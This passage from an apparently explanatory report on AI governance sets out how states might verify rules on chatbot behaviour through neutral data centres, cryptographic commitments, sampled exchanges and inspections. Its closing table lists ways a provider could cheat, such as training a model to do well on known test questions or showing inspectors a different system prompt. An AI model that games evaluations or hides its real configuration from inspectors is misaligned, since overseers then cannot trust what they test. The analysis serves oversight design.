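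Harack and colleagues, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and other institutions, discuss rules about model behavior but leave others to decide what those rules should say. They propose combining three kinds of evidence: a review of the training plan, proof that the developer followed it, and tests of the finished model. Their plan for deployed systems also covers system prompts, inputs and outputs, so it could apply to all three layers.

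Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organization RAND, include "usage norms" in a table of rules that states might verify. A state could require fine-tuning data, input filters or other measures that promote truthfulness, individual rights or respect for international agreements. This comes close to a measures clause. They treat writing precise rules as an unsolved problem outside their scope.

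The proposal by Baker and colleagues covers only AI development or deployment that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would probably qualify, but a news site's voting assistant on a few rented chips would not. The researchers think two of their methods, security features built into chips and devices that monitor traffic between chips, might also work for smaller deployments of leading models.

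Other work is broader. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty that sets a computing threshold. Developers above it would face audits of their models, information security and governance, overseen by an international network of AI safety institutes. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines what AI agreements could borrow from nuclear inspections. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), mentions behavior and use as well as computing power in its discussion of verification.

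### What inspectors would be allowed to see

Providers want to keep their weights and users' conversations secret, and inspectors want to do the same with their test questions. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center that both sides build and secure, where software can examine the material without showing it to either. Applied to the voting norm, their approach could work as follows:

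1. The provider declares which model it will run, on which machines, with which system prompt and filters.
2. Software in the neutral data center checks that the declared configuration complies with the agreement.
3. While the service runs, verified hardware records a cryptographic commitment (which works much like a content hash) to each exchange.
4. Inspectors then choose a random sample of exchanges. The provider can't alter them, because it has already committed to their content.
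5. The neutral data center examines the sample and releases only the results.

If the provider left the neutrality instruction out of 2% of requests, a random sample of 149 exchanges would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those requests. The inspectors could identify it by comparing its prompt with the declared one, without having to judge whether the answer was biased.

Baker and colleagues propose running the inspectors' tests inside protected hardware, as the *Attestable Audits* prototype does, and perhaps releasing only "pass" or "fail". The UK AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy technology. But Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break the protection on current versions of this hardware.

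Human inspectors could do some of the verification before better hardware is ready. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors watch evaluations alongside the developer's staff, or get access to the code if the hardware is not secure enough, though this would expose more secrets. Like Baker and colleagues, they also recommend interviews and whistleblower programs. These may work well for a large training project involving many employees, but they may miss a change to a system prompt, because one person can delete a line without telling anyone.

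None of this is yet a complete system that states could use. In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-center computing, but could after five years of serious effort. They consider deployment generally harder to regulate than development, partly because inspectors need more private information and partly because the same answer may be acceptable in one context and harmful in another.

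Delaying inspections could make them more acceptable. Harack and colleagues suggest that an agreement might let inspectors examine exchanges only after a set period, so any secrets in them would be less current. For a norm about elections, however, a delay of several months could keep inspectors from discovering a violation until after the vote.

### Whether diplomatic texts name a layer

It is unclear whether any current diplomatic text names a layer for a norm on chatbot behavior. The proposals above are research, not agreements between governments. Abraham and Bucknall observe that existing governance obligations apply mainly to a model's weights, although many changes after release are made to prompts, filters and other software.

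The diplomatic talks on autonomous weapons that Harack and colleagues describe have moved away from technical detail. By mid-2025, states were focusing on whether a weapon stays within a responsible chain of human command. Most were applying their own interpretations of the rules and let other countries see very little of how they did so. The EU's ban on sexual images made without consent applies in 27 countries, but it is EU legislation and lets providers choose the layer.

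### Matching norms to layers

The table shows how the annex to a norm-by-norm clause might assign layers to norms. In every row, the finished product must also comply with the norm.

| Kind of norm | Layer to name | Evidence required | Remaining way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help with biological weapons | Weights, with a filter as backup and strict security for the weights | Tests of the model alone, before and after attempts to retrain it; filter error rates; security inspections | Retrain a secret copy on undeclared chips |
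| No help with cyberattacks, except for approved defenders | Filter | Paired tests with the filter on and off; records of who gets which version | Approve attackers as defenders |
| No sexual images of real people without their consent | Filter on hosted products; weights if the developer publishes them | Tests on every surface; filter logs; for open models, tests of the weights before release | Leave the filter off on an obscure surface |
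| No recommendation of political parties | Weights and system prompt | Matched political questions with and without the prompt; random samples of the full text the model received | Steer the answers through the choice of search results |
| No flattery that distorts factual answers | Weights | Tests of the model alone, including invented user memories and long conversations; reward records | Train the model to do well on known test questions |
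| Election information that follows national rules | System prompt, switched by country | The prompt for each country; a change log; random samples of real requests | Send inspectors' accounts a different prompt |
| No help with violating the agreement itself | Weights | Partial repetition of training; tests under prompts that encourage violations | Use a different model for the violation |
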